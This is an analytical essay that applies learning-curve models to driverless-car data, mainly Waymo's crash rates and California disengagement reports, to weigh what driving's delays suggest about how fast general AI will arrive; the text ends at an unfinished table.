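# Learning curves in autonomous driving as evidence about how fast general AI capability arrives

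## What is a learning curve, and what is driving supposed to show about general AI?

A learning curve relates how well or how cheaply people can make something to how much experience they have making it. The idea comes from aircraft manufacturing between the world wars. Engineers and economists have since fitted learning curves to ships, machine tools, semiconductors and solar panels. Driverless cars are a more recent and disputed case. They came years later than their developers expected, and the usual explanation is that rare situations on the road took far longer to master than common ones. Some people who work on AI therefore expect that general AI, meaning AI able to do most of the cognitive work that people do, will also look close for a long time before it arrives. Whether they are right depends partly on what sort of curve driving followed, and on how much of the delay had to do with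 learning rather than other causes.

### Wright's law

The American aeronautical engineer Theodore P. Wright began in 1922 to study how the cost of aeroplanes varied with the number built, and published the results in 1936. As Colasuonno (1967), in *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, sets out, Wright related the average labour hours per aircraft to the number of aircraft built so far, and found a straight line when both axes were logarithmic. Later writers usually apply the same form to the cost of each unit:

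c = A x^(−b)

Here c is the cost of a unit, x is cumulative production, A is the cost of the first unit, and b is the learning exponent. A larger b means that cost falls faster with experience. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so cost falls by the fraction 1 − 2^(−b), which is called the learning rate. *Wright meets Markowitz* (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2018) reports that most measured learning rates lie between 5% and 40%.

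If b = 0.32, 2^(−0.32) is about 0.80, so each doubling of cumulative production cuts the labour per aeroplane by about 20%. If the first aeroplane takes 100,000 hours of labour, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the eighth about 51,000. Those three doublings required only seven more aeroplanes, but a manufacturer that has already built a thousand must build another seven thousand to get the same percentage saving.

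The 20% figure is familiar. The aircraft industry had a rule of thumb called the "Eighty Per Cent Curve", and RAND's *An Airframe Production Function* examined how reliable it was. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* reports that solar panels have had a learning rate of about 20% for more than four decades.

Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences* tests how well Wright's law fits a real factory, the Boeing plant in Seattle that built the B-17 bomber. Each airframe took 142,837 hours of direct labour in September 1941 and 15,316 in August 1944. A standard fit gives b = 0.472, or a 27.9% fall in hours per doubling of cumulative output. But hours per airframe then rose to 21,357 in December 1944, as the plant cut back production. Wright's law predicts that hours keep falling as cumulative output grows, so it cannot explain this rise. The regularity it describes also has several possible causes.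 Mishina warns that the simple fit is biased, and that cumulative output and the rate of output usually rise together, which makes it hard to separate learning from economies of scale.

The c in the formula can measure something other than cost. *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space* (2021) states the law for performance in general, which may be cheapness, speed or some measure of quality. For a driverless car, c could be failures per mile and x the miles driven. But the large statistical tests of Wright's law use unit costs, so applying it to failures goes beyond what they tested. The same car would also have a different exponent depending on whether x is miles on public roads, simulated miles or hours of engineering, all of which count as experience in some sense.

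### From experience to calendar time

Forecasts name dates, and Wright's law contains none. To get a date out of it one has to know how fast experience accumulates. Suppose experience grows exponentially at rate g per year, so that x(t) = x₀e^(gt). Substituting this into Wright's law gives

c(t) = A x₀^(−b) e^(−bgt)

Cost, or the failure rate, then falls exponentially with time at a rate of b times g. Moore's law, in its general form, describes this steady exponential fall. The original law was the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. Progress over time can therefore be slow because either b or g is small. Three invented cases show the difference.

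| Case | Learning rate (per doubling of experience) | Growth of experience | Fall in failure rate per year | Years to halve the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learning, fast growth (b = 0.32) | 20% | doubles every year | 20% | 3 |
| Quick learning, slow growth (b = 0.32) | 20% | 10% a year | 3% | 23 |
| Poor learning, fast growth (b = 0.044) | 3% | doubles every year | 3% | 23 |

Yearly figures alone can't show whether a system learns quickly from slowly growing experience or learns poorly from experience that grows fast. But a larger fleet would greatly speed up progress in the first case and help much less in the second, where experience already doubles every year with little improvement.

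Experience need not grow exponentially. A test fleet of fixed size adds the same number of miles each year. With b = 0.32, its failure rate falls by 20% between the end of the first year and the end of the second, but the next 20% drop takes until the end of the fourth year, and the one after that until the end of the eighth. Progress per year slows even though each doubling of total miles still reduces the failure rate by the same percentage.

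In most industries the two laws are hard to tell apart. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, fitted several proposed laws to the early years of cost and production data for 62 technologies and checked the forecasts against the later years. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The two were nearly tied because cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, which makes the laws equivalent. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, found a similar result for 51 products. They add that Wright's law can forecast much better than a time trend only where the growth of cumulative production fluctuates a lot.

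The Second World War caused fluctuations of that sort, since governments ordered weapons because of the war, not because weapons had become cheaper. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, cite an analysis of those data in which growing experience and a separate time trend contributed about equally to the fall in costs. If driving is similar, miles driven explain only part of the improvement. A car company can also use better chips and machine-learning methods developed elsewhere, even if its own cars drive no more miles.

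### Measuring a driverless car

Most driving consists of situations that a car has met many thousands of times. The long tail is the large set of other situations, each of them rare, such as a police officer waving traffic onto the wrong side of the road or a mattress sliding off a van. Together they account for a large share of the remaining failures, but each is so rare that fixing one removes only a small fraction of the total.

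Companies first test their cars with a safety driver, who sits in the vehicle and can take over. A disengagement happens when the safety driver or the system ends autonomous mode because of a failure or safety concern. Driverless miles are miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, which began as Google's driverless-car project, calls them rider-only miles. A car with a safety driver can fail every few hundred miles and still be a useful test vehicle because the human usually catches the mistake, whereas a driverless car has to drive on or come to a safe stop.

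The operating area is the set of roads, speeds and weather conditions in which a driverless system is allowed to run. Failures per mile are hard to interpret because they depend on the operating area as well as on how well the system drives. A company can lower its failure rate by keeping to wide, dry streets, and the rate can stay flat while the system improves if the company keeps moving its cars onto harder roads.

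Engineers often count reliability in nines. Each added nine cuts the failure rate tenfold, as when success rises from 99% to 99.9%. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he described progress in driving as a "march of nines" in which every nine takes the same amount of work.

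Karpathy's claim that each nine takes a constant amount of work is not quite what Wright's law implies. Under that law, experience must grow by a factor of 10^(1/b) to add a nine, which is tenfold if b = 1 but about 1,300-fold if b = 0.32. Each nine therefore takes far more miles than the one before. Karpathy's claim can still be right if "work" means something like years of effort at a company whose experience keeps growing exponentially.

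The number of nines still to go matters as much as the pace. If the failure rate now is f₀ and the rate acceptable for an empty car is f*, the wait in years is

T = ln(f₀/f*) / (b g)

So a technology can arrive late because it learns poorly, because its experience grows slowly, or because it needed a lot of improvement to begin with. Karpathy guessed that Tesla got through two or three nines in about five years. This is an offhand recollection rather than data, but if it is right, the failure rate fell by 60% to 75% a year. Few people would call that slow, and Karpathy's point was that more nines remained.

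Reliability is also only one of the curves involved. The others are cost per mile and the scale of deployment, measured in cars or in driverless miles per week, and the three can progress at different rates. In the same interview, Karpathy attributed the small size of Waymo's fleet to economics. He also suspected that remote staff did more of the work than passengers realised, though he admitted he didn't know the specifics of Waymo's system. On that account, the cars were reliable enough to run with no driver inside but still too expensive to deploy widely. The claim that "self-driving took a long time" could refer to any of the three curves, and evidence about one does not settle how fast the others progressed.

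### The argument from driving

The case for expecting general AI to arrive slowly, of which Karpathy gives one version, runs as follows:

1. Driving looked nearly solved in demonstrations.
2. The long tail of rare situations then made progress slow.
3. General cognitive work has a long tail too.
4. So general AI will arrive slowly.

Self-driving cars looked nearly ready years ago. The radio programme 99% Invisible described Google's early cars as merging onto freeways and avoiding pedestrians with little or no intervention from anyone inside. Karpathy recalled that a faultless ride around Palo Alto in about 2014 led him to conclude that the technology was very close. Developers' dated promises are also evidence of how close it seemed. But a short demonstration is a poor measure of reliability. A car that fails once every thousand miles has a 98% chance of completing a 20-mile ride without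 a fault. A car that fails once every million miles will almost certainly complete it too, so a passenger would probably not notice the difference from one ride.

The long-tail claim is that progress in autonomous driving was slow and that rare situations were the cause. Showing that progress was slow requires separate figures over time for disengagements, driverless miles, crashes and costs. Even a clear record of delay would not establish the cause, because a small test fleet, expensive sensors, cautious regulators or neural networks that were too small could each have produced one. If rare situations were the cause, the failures left at each stage should be many and varied, and fixing them one by one should bring less and less improvement. A change of method that removed a large share of them at once would be evidence against the long-tail explanation.

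Every complicated job probably has a long tail of rare situations. For frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, the more important questions are how often the models fail in those situations, how quickly that rate is falling, and how many nines of reliability the work needs. Measurements that count a task as done when a model succeeds half the time bear on these questions only indirectly, since an employer may need 99%. However, a great deal of office work goes through drafts and checks that catch mistakes with little effort, whereas a self-driving car cannot redo a mistake made in traffic. Karpathy accepts that casual programming can tolerate errors but thinks that serious production software cannot, because one mistake there may expose the personal data of millions of people.

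The conclusion follows from the three premises only if general AI also resembles driving in its learning exponent, the growth of its experience and the distance left to cover, or at least in their combined effect on T. A domain with a very long tail could still improve quickly if its experience grew a thousandfold in a year. The records of other technologies give some idea of which features go with a small exponent and whether driving was unusual.

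How slow self-driving has been also depends on the start and end dates chosen. Karpathy counts from a self-driving truck that Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated in 1986, and considers the job finished only when people no longer need a driving licence. By that measure, it was still unfinished in 2025, after about four decades. Counting from the Palo Alto ride to the first paid trip in a driverless car gives a much shorter delay, and so a different forecast for general AI.

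## When were driverless cars promised, and what has happened since they arrived?

In the 2010s, "self-driving car" could mean a private car that drives anywhere while its owner sleeps, or a driverless taxi that serves part of one city. Waymo opened a taxi service of that kind to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Nobody sells the private car described above, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American road-safety research body, notes in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that vehicles that can drive themselves in all conditions do not yet exist. How wrong a forecast was therefore depends on which product the forecaster meant.

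### The forecasts

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, made the best-known forecasts. *AGI Has Been Delayed*, a May 2019 blog post by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, quotes a list of them from the website The Ringer. Brooks, who ran a research group at MIT and founded several robot companies, published dated predictions of his own on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since. Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project and later the start-up Aurora, began as an optimist and became more cautious.

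| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urmson | before 2019 | Driverless cars so common that his son needs no licence | 2020 | Unmet after 6 years |
| Musk | 2015 | Teslas with "complete autonomy" | 2017 | Unmet after 9 years |
| Musk | 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | 2017 | Not done by May 2019 |
| Musk | 2017 | People sleep safely in moving Teslas | about 2019 | Unmet after 7 years |
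| Musk | 2019 | A million Teslas that need nobody's attention | 2020 | Unmet after 6 years |
| Brooks | 2018 | Driverless taxis with fixed stops in one major US city | 2021 or later | Waymo opened in Phoenix in 2020 |
| Brooks | 2018 | Driverless taxis in ten major US cities | 2025 or later | Waymo served five at the end of 2025 |
| Brooks | 2018 | Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 or later | Open |
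| Brooks | 2018 | Driverless taxis that stop anywhere in part of a major city | 2032 or later | Nearly met in San Francisco by 2024 |
| Urmson | 2019 | Small deployments | 2024 | Met in 2020 |
| Urmson | 2019 | Tens of thousands of driverless vehicles | 2024 | Waymo had 1,500 in May 2025 |

Excluding the coast-to-coast drive, Musk's forecasts and Urmson's early one have missed by at least six to nine years, and the error is still growing. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) reprints twenty forecasts by other executives that Brooks collected in 2017. He finds that none of the eighteen due by 2025 has come true. Executives were also selling cars and raising money, so their dates are weak evidence of what their engineers believed.

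Brooks's count uses a strict definition, under which a taxi is not driverless if remote staff can tell it what to do. Every American service employs such staff. His 2019 post set an easier test, which required an autonomous taxi to operate without a safety driver, carry paying members of the public to destinations they chose, and share ordinary streets with human drivers. Waymo's service passes that test, and by that standard a forecast of driverless taxis for 2018 would have been two years too early.

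His own record is good, but most of his predictions take the form "no earlier than", so only an early arrival can refute them. He predicted that a driverless taxi that stops anywhere would come no earlier than 2032, then conceded in January 2025 that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date. He defends the prediction by arguing that people still help the cars and that Waymo's cars are more selective about where they stop than a human driver is.

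Urmson predicted the start of driverless service better than its size. Brooks quoted him as expecting driverless cars to spread "over the next 30 to 50 years". In a fuller quotation that a reader posted under Brooks's post, Urmson expected small deployments within five years, followed by decades of wider adoption. The small deployments came in about 18 months. But Urmson also expected tens of thousands of vehicles within five years, and a year after that deadline the largest American fleet was still far below that number.

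### From Phoenix to half a million rides a week

After Phoenix, Waymo opened in San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023, Austin on a limited basis in 2024, and Atlanta in 2025. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the full study behind the IIHS announcement, gives the driverless miles by city. Waymo drove 74,000 miles in Phoenix in 2020. In 2024 it drove 20.9 million there, 13.5 million in San Francisco and 5.03 million in Los Angeles. Its total since 2020 was roughly 50 million miles at the end of 2024 and 170.7 million a year later, and it reached 271.3 million by June 2026.

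| Period | Driverless miles (millions) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2024, miles per year | 0.074 to about 40 | 5 months |
| 2024 to 2025, miles per year | about 40 to about 120 | 8 months |
| Last quarter of 2025 to second quarter of 2026, miles per quarter in four cities | 43.6 to 47.5 | 4 years |

The first row makes Waymo's growth look especially fast because the company started from almost nothing. The last row makes it look too slow, because it covers only Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, and much of the recent growth may have been in newer cities. Passenger numbers include the newer cities. Waymo first gave more than a million rides in a month in spring 2025, or about 230,000 a week, according to its *2025 year in review* (2025). By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less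 than humans* (2026). Rides therefore took about a year and a half to double.

Growth in Waymo's total mileage has slowed, which affects any learning curve that measures experience in miles. The total more than tripled in 2025. At the pace of the second quarter of 2026, the combined total for the five places where Waymo publishes figures would take about 16 months to double.

No American rival has come close to Waymo since Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, shut down. In 2023 Cruise ran driverless taxis in San Francisco and several other cities. That October, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which then dragged the person along the road. Brooks writes that Cruise was not entirely open about the incident. Cruise stopped driverless operation the same month, and General Motors disbanded the company in December 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about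 AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) lists traffic jams and interference with emergency crews among the authorities' reasons for ordering robotaxis off the streets. Cruise also admitted that remote staff had stepped in a few per cent of the time. It never published its driverless mileage in a form that would let outsiders calculate a crash rate, so they cannot tell whether its cars were more dangerous per mile than Waymo's.

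Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars and an employee in the front passenger seat of each. By October, it had reported at least seven accidents. That month Musk said the fleet would grow to 500 by the end of the year, and in November he said it would double. In a mid-2026 review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks still described Tesla's taxis as having a person on board or in a car following behind.

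Amazon's Zoox runs driverless vehicles with no steering wheel in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. At the start of 2026, its rides were free and open only to people who had applied to the company. Brooks put Zoox two years behind Waymo. By mid-2026 it had expanded its service area in San Francisco, but Brooks still did not consider the service really open to the public.

### How often the cars crash

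Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on ordinary streets in the same counties. For its own cars, it counts every injury crash that federal rules require it to report, regardless of fault. For human drivers, it starts from police records and raises the figure to account for the 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to police. It also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

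Waymo found that its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over the 271.3 million miles to June 2026, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. The Waymo rate is based on about 183 crashes, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.58 to 0.78. If the human figure is right, that interval corresponds to a reduction of between 79% and 85%.

The human figure is the weaker part of the comparison because it relies on a correction for unreported crashes. Without that correction, it would be about 2.6, and the reduction would be 74%. Waymo says the national correction may not fit its cities. But crashes severe enough to set off an airbag, which Waymo does not correct for underreporting, were also 82% rarer. Crashes causing serious injuries fell even further, to about three, compared with the 58 expected at the human rate. Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to support a statistical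 conclusion about deaths alone.

Teoh and colleagues instead left the human police records as they were and removed the Waymo crashes that a person would not have reported. They narrowed 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024, many of them duplicates, to 736 crashes across all companies that happened on public roads with the automation engaged. The three authors read the descriptions and judged whether "a reasonable person" would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved a driverless Waymo.

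Those 64 crashes over about 50 million miles amount to 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. The gap was widest for crashes in which the Waymo hit another vehicle from behind, which were 91% less frequent. Other drivers rear-ended Waymos 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars, though that difference could be due to chance.

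The judgements about police reports are subjective, and Waymo still supplies the mileage data. The results also vary by city. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and slightly more in Austin, where the sample was small. The San Francisco figure may understate the reduction, because the human crash data covers the whole urban area, while Waymo drove mainly in the dense city, where crashes are more common.

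Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, almost the same reduction that Waymo found. They counted crashes so differently that their rates for both Waymo and human drivers were less than half of those Waymo calculated, but the ratio between the two rates hardly changed. I would expect a large error in either method to have made the two estimates of the reduction differ more.

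Part of the reduction arose because 31 of the 64 Waymos were empty, so fewer people could get hurt. Empty cars cannot explain why crashes of all kinds were rarer, and both studies also count injuries to people outside the car.

### Has the crash rate fallen with experience?

A driverless car can be much safer than a human driver even if it hasn't become safer with more miles. Waymo's injury crash rate even seems to have risen since its earliest results. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over the first 7.1 million miles. Waymo's figure in late 2025 was 0.74.

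The two numbers are based on different definitions. In October 2024, Waymo began to count crashes where the report mentioned an injury of unknown severity, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025). A later correction in the same notes shows that the old definition had missed eight cases in the data to July 2024, by which time the cars had driven about 25 million miles. Those eight cases add about 0.3 per million miles, which is nearly the whole difference.

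The October 2024 change also undermines a comparison that appears to show learning. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes went from 73% to 81% in about six months, which Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*, from early 2025, calls a significant improvement. But Waymo widened its definition and reweighted the human benchmark between the two figures. The reduction in airbag crashes went from 84% to 83% over the same period.

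The four later releases use a consistent definition, so they are easier to compare. The earliest dates from September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025).

| Data to | Total driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 127.2 | 0.74 | 3.97 | 81.4% |
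| December 2025 | 170.7 | 0.71 | 3.90 | 81.7% |
| March 2026 | 220.6 | 0.71 | 3.91 | 81.9% |
| June 2026 | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82.1% |

These are running totals, so the earlier miles in each row obscure recent change. Subtracting the September 2025 totals from the June 2026 totals leaves only the newer miles. In the four cities that appear in every release, Waymo had about 82 injury crashes in 135.5 million newer miles, or 0.60 per million. That rate was 18% lower than in the earlier miles, but with so few crashes, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 39% fall to a 10% rise.

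Los Angeles, where Waymo's crash rate is relatively high, also grew from a fifth of the miles to almost a third. With each city's share of miles held constant, the crash rate fell 23%, and the uncertainty interval still just includes no change. Most of the fall comes from San Francisco, where the rate dropped from 0.88 to 0.48. But Waymo spread south through the suburbs to San Jose during 2025, and the human benchmark crash rate is about 29% lower for the newer miles there than for the older ones. Easier roads probably account for a good part of San Francisco's improvement.

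The yearly figures in Teoh and colleagues also suggest a falling crash rate, and are just as uncertain. Waymo's rate of crashes that a person would report fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, and it fell in both Phoenix and San Francisco. However, the 2023 rate is based on only 16 crashes, and the uncertainty interval for the change runs from a 62% fall to a 19% rise.

I think the crash rate has probably fallen, but slowly. If Waymo's injury crashes had followed Wright's law with the 20% learning rate common in manufacturing, the miles after September 2025 would have been about 40% safer than those before. That is about the largest improvement the data allow, and a learning rate near zero also fits them.

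Injury crashes may also be a poor measure of what the software has learned, because other people cause most of them. Understanding AI read the reports of 38 Waymo crashes between July 2024 and February 2025 that involved an injury or an airbag. Only one was clearly Waymo's fault, and three were hard to judge. In 16, the Waymo was not moving. Those judgements rely largely on Waymo's own descriptions, but insurance claims support them. Across 25 million miles of Waymo driving, Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re counted two injury claims that might succeed, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers.

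Better software can prevent some crashes that other drivers cause, for instance by braking less abruptly, but it can do little about a speeding car that hits a Waymo waiting at a red light. Even if Waymo's own mistakes halved every year, its crash rate would eventually level off because other people would still run into its cars. The public crash record therefore cannot show how fast Waymo's mistakes are disappearing. Disengagements in testing, which California publishes, are a more direct measure, but they have their own problems.

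### Failures outside the crash statistics

Some of the most disruptive failures have injured nobody. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but, in some cases, to request confirmation from a remote employee. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and stationary Waymos blocked junctions until the company suspended service in the area. On 4 July 2026, Waymos caused another jam lasting several hours as crowds gathered for fireworks near the Golden Gate Bridge.

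The power cut shows that rare situations are not always independent events. Any one car rarely meets a traffic light that has lost power, and one employee can deal with it quickly when it happens. But a blackout causes the same problem for hundreds of cars within minutes, so a support team sized for an ordinary day is far too small. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they would need human help less often.

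Remote help is a normal part of the service. Brooks distinguishes three groups: customer agents whom passengers can call, remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead signal or turn the other way, and gig workers who go out to close doors that passengers leave open. The remote staff give instructions but do not steer. Waymo says that remote assistance has been part of the design from the beginning and helped it expand safely, and that an outside audit found its programme in line with good industry practice. It does not publish how often the cars need this help. Brooks reports a belief that they need it every few miles, but offers no data. Without that figure, the safety record reflects the cars and staff together, and nobody outside Waymo can say how much of the long tail of rare situations the software handles by itself.

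Freeways are another gap, because both crash studies cover only ordinary streets. Waymo began taking selected passengers on Bay Area freeways in late 2025. It withdrew from freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents and later returned, but on 11 November 2026 California barred its driverless cars from them. According to Fortune, several cars had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Its cars continued to carry passengers on city streets.

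## What do California's disengagement reports show?

Disengagements should reflect the software's errors more closely than crashes do, because a safety driver usually takes over before a mistake causes damage. California has published disengagement counts for a decade, and Claims Journal (2020) called them the only standardised measure of the technology then available to the American public.

### Who has to report

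Since 2014, California has required companies that test autonomous vehicles on its public roads to report their disengagements to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) every year. The rule applies to testing with or without a safety driver. A reporting year runs from 1 December to 30 November. Under the California Code of Regulations, a company had to describe the circumstances of each disengagement in plain language and say whether the software, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger initiated it. It also had to give the miles each car drove autonomously each month.

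The reports leave out a lot of driving. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), they exclude driving on private roads, in other states and in simulation, as well as any system below Level 3 on the scale of the engineering body SAE International. A system at Level 3 or above does all of the driving in at least some conditions, while a person must constantly supervise a Level 2 system. Tesla classes its system as Level 2 and reports nothing, so outside estimates for its cars rely on figures that owners collect. Cars that run under a deployment permit, which a company needs for a commercial service, are also exempt.

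### Waymo's record

Waymo has the longest useful series. Its own posts, beginning with *Accelerating the pace of learning*, cover 2015 to 2018, and Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, gives the exact counts for 2017 and 2018. The later rows come from Crowe's *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (2021), dot.LA, The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024) and Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*.

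| Year to November | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | about 424,000 | 341 | about 1,240 |
| 2016 | 635,868 | 124 | 5,128 |
| 2017 | 352,544 | 63 | 5,596 |
| 2018 | 1,255,997 | 114 | 11,017 |
| 2019 | about 1,454,000 | 110 | 13,219 |
| 2020 | 628,839 | 21 | 29,945 |
| 2021 | about 2.3 million | 292 | about 8,000 |
| 2023 | 3,669,962 | 212 | 17,311 |
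| 2025 | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |

The series has no figures for 2022 or 2024. Consumer Watchdog notes that Waymo did better in 2025 than in 2024, so the 2024 figure was below the 2025 figure of 19,234.

Between 2015 and 2020, the distance between disengagements grew 24-fold, a doubling time of about one year. The doubling time was about two and a half years for 2015 to 2025, and almost five years for 2016 to 2025. More than half of the doublings over the decade came between 2015 and 2016, so leaving out the first year halves the apparent speed.

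Fits of Wright's law depend just as much on which years are included. The exponents below come from fitting a straight line to the logarithm of miles per disengagement against the logarithm of cumulative test miles in California. The fits assume three million test miles for each of the two missing years.

| Years fitted | Learning exponent b | 95% confidence interval | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
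| 2015 to 2020 | 1.15 | 0.78 to 1.51 | 55% |
| 2015 to 2025 | 0.63 | 0.26 to 1.01 | 35% |
| 2016 to 2025 | 0.42 | 0 to 0.85 | 25% |
| 2021 to 2025 | 0.88 | only three points | 46% |

The assumption about the missing years has little effect on the exponent for 2015 to 2025. It would be 0.70 if Waymo had driven no test miles in either 2022 or 2024, and 0.60 if it had driven every safety-driver mile in the state in both years. The choice of which years to fit matters far more. Extrapolating from the first six years would have given a forecast of about 35,000 miles per disengagement for 2021 and about 117,000 for 2025, and the 2025 forecast would have been six times too high.

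Even the lowest of these learning rates is respectable by industrial standards, and the rate for 2015 to 2020 is well above the usual range. On this measure, Waymo learned quickly from each doubling of its test miles, at least until 2020. This may be partly because its engineers could learn a lot from a single failure. Waymo described building hundreds and sometimes thousands of simulated variations on each disengagement, with other road users at different positions and speeds.

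The exponent also depends on what counts as experience. From the end of 2016 to the end of 2018, Waymo's cumulative test miles in California grew by a factor of 2.5, which gives an exponent of 0.83. But Waymo was also testing in other states, and it put its total on public roads at more than 10 million miles by the end of 2018, up from about 2.5 million two years earlier. The same improvement measured against that faster growth gives an exponent of only 0.55. Simulated miles grew faster still, perhaps from one billion to seven billion, which would lower the exponent to about 0.4.

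The long-tail explanation predicts that progress should slow as the common failures disappear. The evidence on whether it was slowing by 2020 rests on very few disengagements. The exponent was about 1.25 from 2015 to 2017. It was 0.80 from 2017 to 2019, which looks like the expected slowdown, but extending that period to 2020 raises it to 1.38, which suggests progress sped up. The 1.38 depends on only 21 disengagements in 2020, when the pandemic halted testing for months. With so few events, the true average distance between disengagements that year could have been between about 20,000 and 48,000 miles.

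### The fall in 2021

In 2021, Waymo's miles per disengagement fell by almost three quarters. Its test cars had 292 disengagements over 2.3 million miles, compared with about 77 expected at the 2020 rate, a difference too large for chance to explain.

Waymo attributed the drop to its move to a new vehicle, built on a Jaguar, according to *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more*, a 2022 post on 4brad by the driverless-car commentator Brad Templeton. Templeton added that Waymo had also shifted its testing from Silicon Valley to San Francisco, a much more complex place to drive. An analyst quoted in Choi's *California DMV Stats Reveal Autonomous Driving Safety Efforts* also suspected that San Francisco's dense traffic and many cyclists contributed. Because Waymo changed the vehicle and the city together, the reports cannot show how much each contributed.

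If the city was the main cause, the fall is evidence for one kind of long tail. Software that had become reliable on suburban streets would have met new situations that it handled badly, so part of its earlier reliability would have been specific to the place. If the vehicle was the main cause, the fall is better evidence of how much reliability is lost when sensors and hardware change. Waymo had warned in its post on the 2018 figures that disengagements would occur whenever it entered new territory or introduced new skills, and described them as useful for finding faults.

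The figure then doubled in two years, from about 8,000 miles in 2021 to 17,311 in 2023. It rose by only 11% over the next two years, which could be due to chance. Even in 2025 it was below the 2020 peak, but the count for 2020 is small, so that difference could also be due to chance.

### What the statistical models add

Annual averages discard most of the detail in the reports, and several groups of statisticians have fitted models to the finer data. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) used reliability-growth models, which software engineers developed for ordinary programs. These models assume that a program contains many faults, each of which causes failures at random. When a fault causes a failure, the engineers try to fix it, and the time to the next failure tends to lengthen. The models differ in how much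 they assume each fault contributes to the overall failure rate.

Zhao and colleagues applied eight such models to Waymo's disengagements. Because the early reports gave only monthly totals, they placed each disengagement at a random point within its month. After every disengagement, each model predicted the distance to the next one. The predictions differed between models, and most models' predictions were consistently too long or consistently too short. The researchers then used each model's past errors to correct its later predictions, which made most of the models' predictions similar. The best estimate of the median distance to the next disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles.

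That estimate agrees well with the annual record. If disengagements happen at random at a constant rate, the median gap is about 69% of the average gap, so Waymo's 2018 average of 11,017 miles implies a median of about 7,600. It is less clear whether the models predicted the 2018 figure or were fitted to data that included it. Zhao and colleagues report 528 disengagements over 51 months. Waymo's four annual counts to November 2018 add up to 642, and the first three add up to 528. If the data stopped in 2017, the models forecast the following year accurately.

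They also warned that a good record of forecasts is little evidence that a prediction made just after a software update will be accurate. The update may have made the car worse, and this would not show up in the model's data until the next failure. Waymo's 2021 results are an extreme example, since a new vehicle and a new city ended a six-year trend.

From December 2017, companies had to give the exact date of each disengagement. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) used the first two years of dated events to model how four companies' disengagement rates changed over time. It used both standard formulas from software engineering and a curve that assumes no particular shape. It estimated that Waymo's rate fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 per thousand miles and Cruise's from about 0.2 to 0.05. Pony AI's fell from about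 10 to 0.1, but all of its early events came from two cars that had driven very little. Zoox's stayed at about 0.6. The paper found no sign that some cars in a fleet were more prone to disengage than others.

In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (September 2026), Pan, Hong and Xie reanalyzed the same 479 disengagements with a simpler model. For each company, they estimated a constant monthly percentage change in disengagements per mile. They also allowed for disengagements varying more from month to month than chance alone would produce, perhaps because routes and fleets change. The last two columns below convert their monthly estimates into yearly ones.

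| Company | Disengagements | Monthly trend (standard error) | Change in rate per year | 95% confidence interval |
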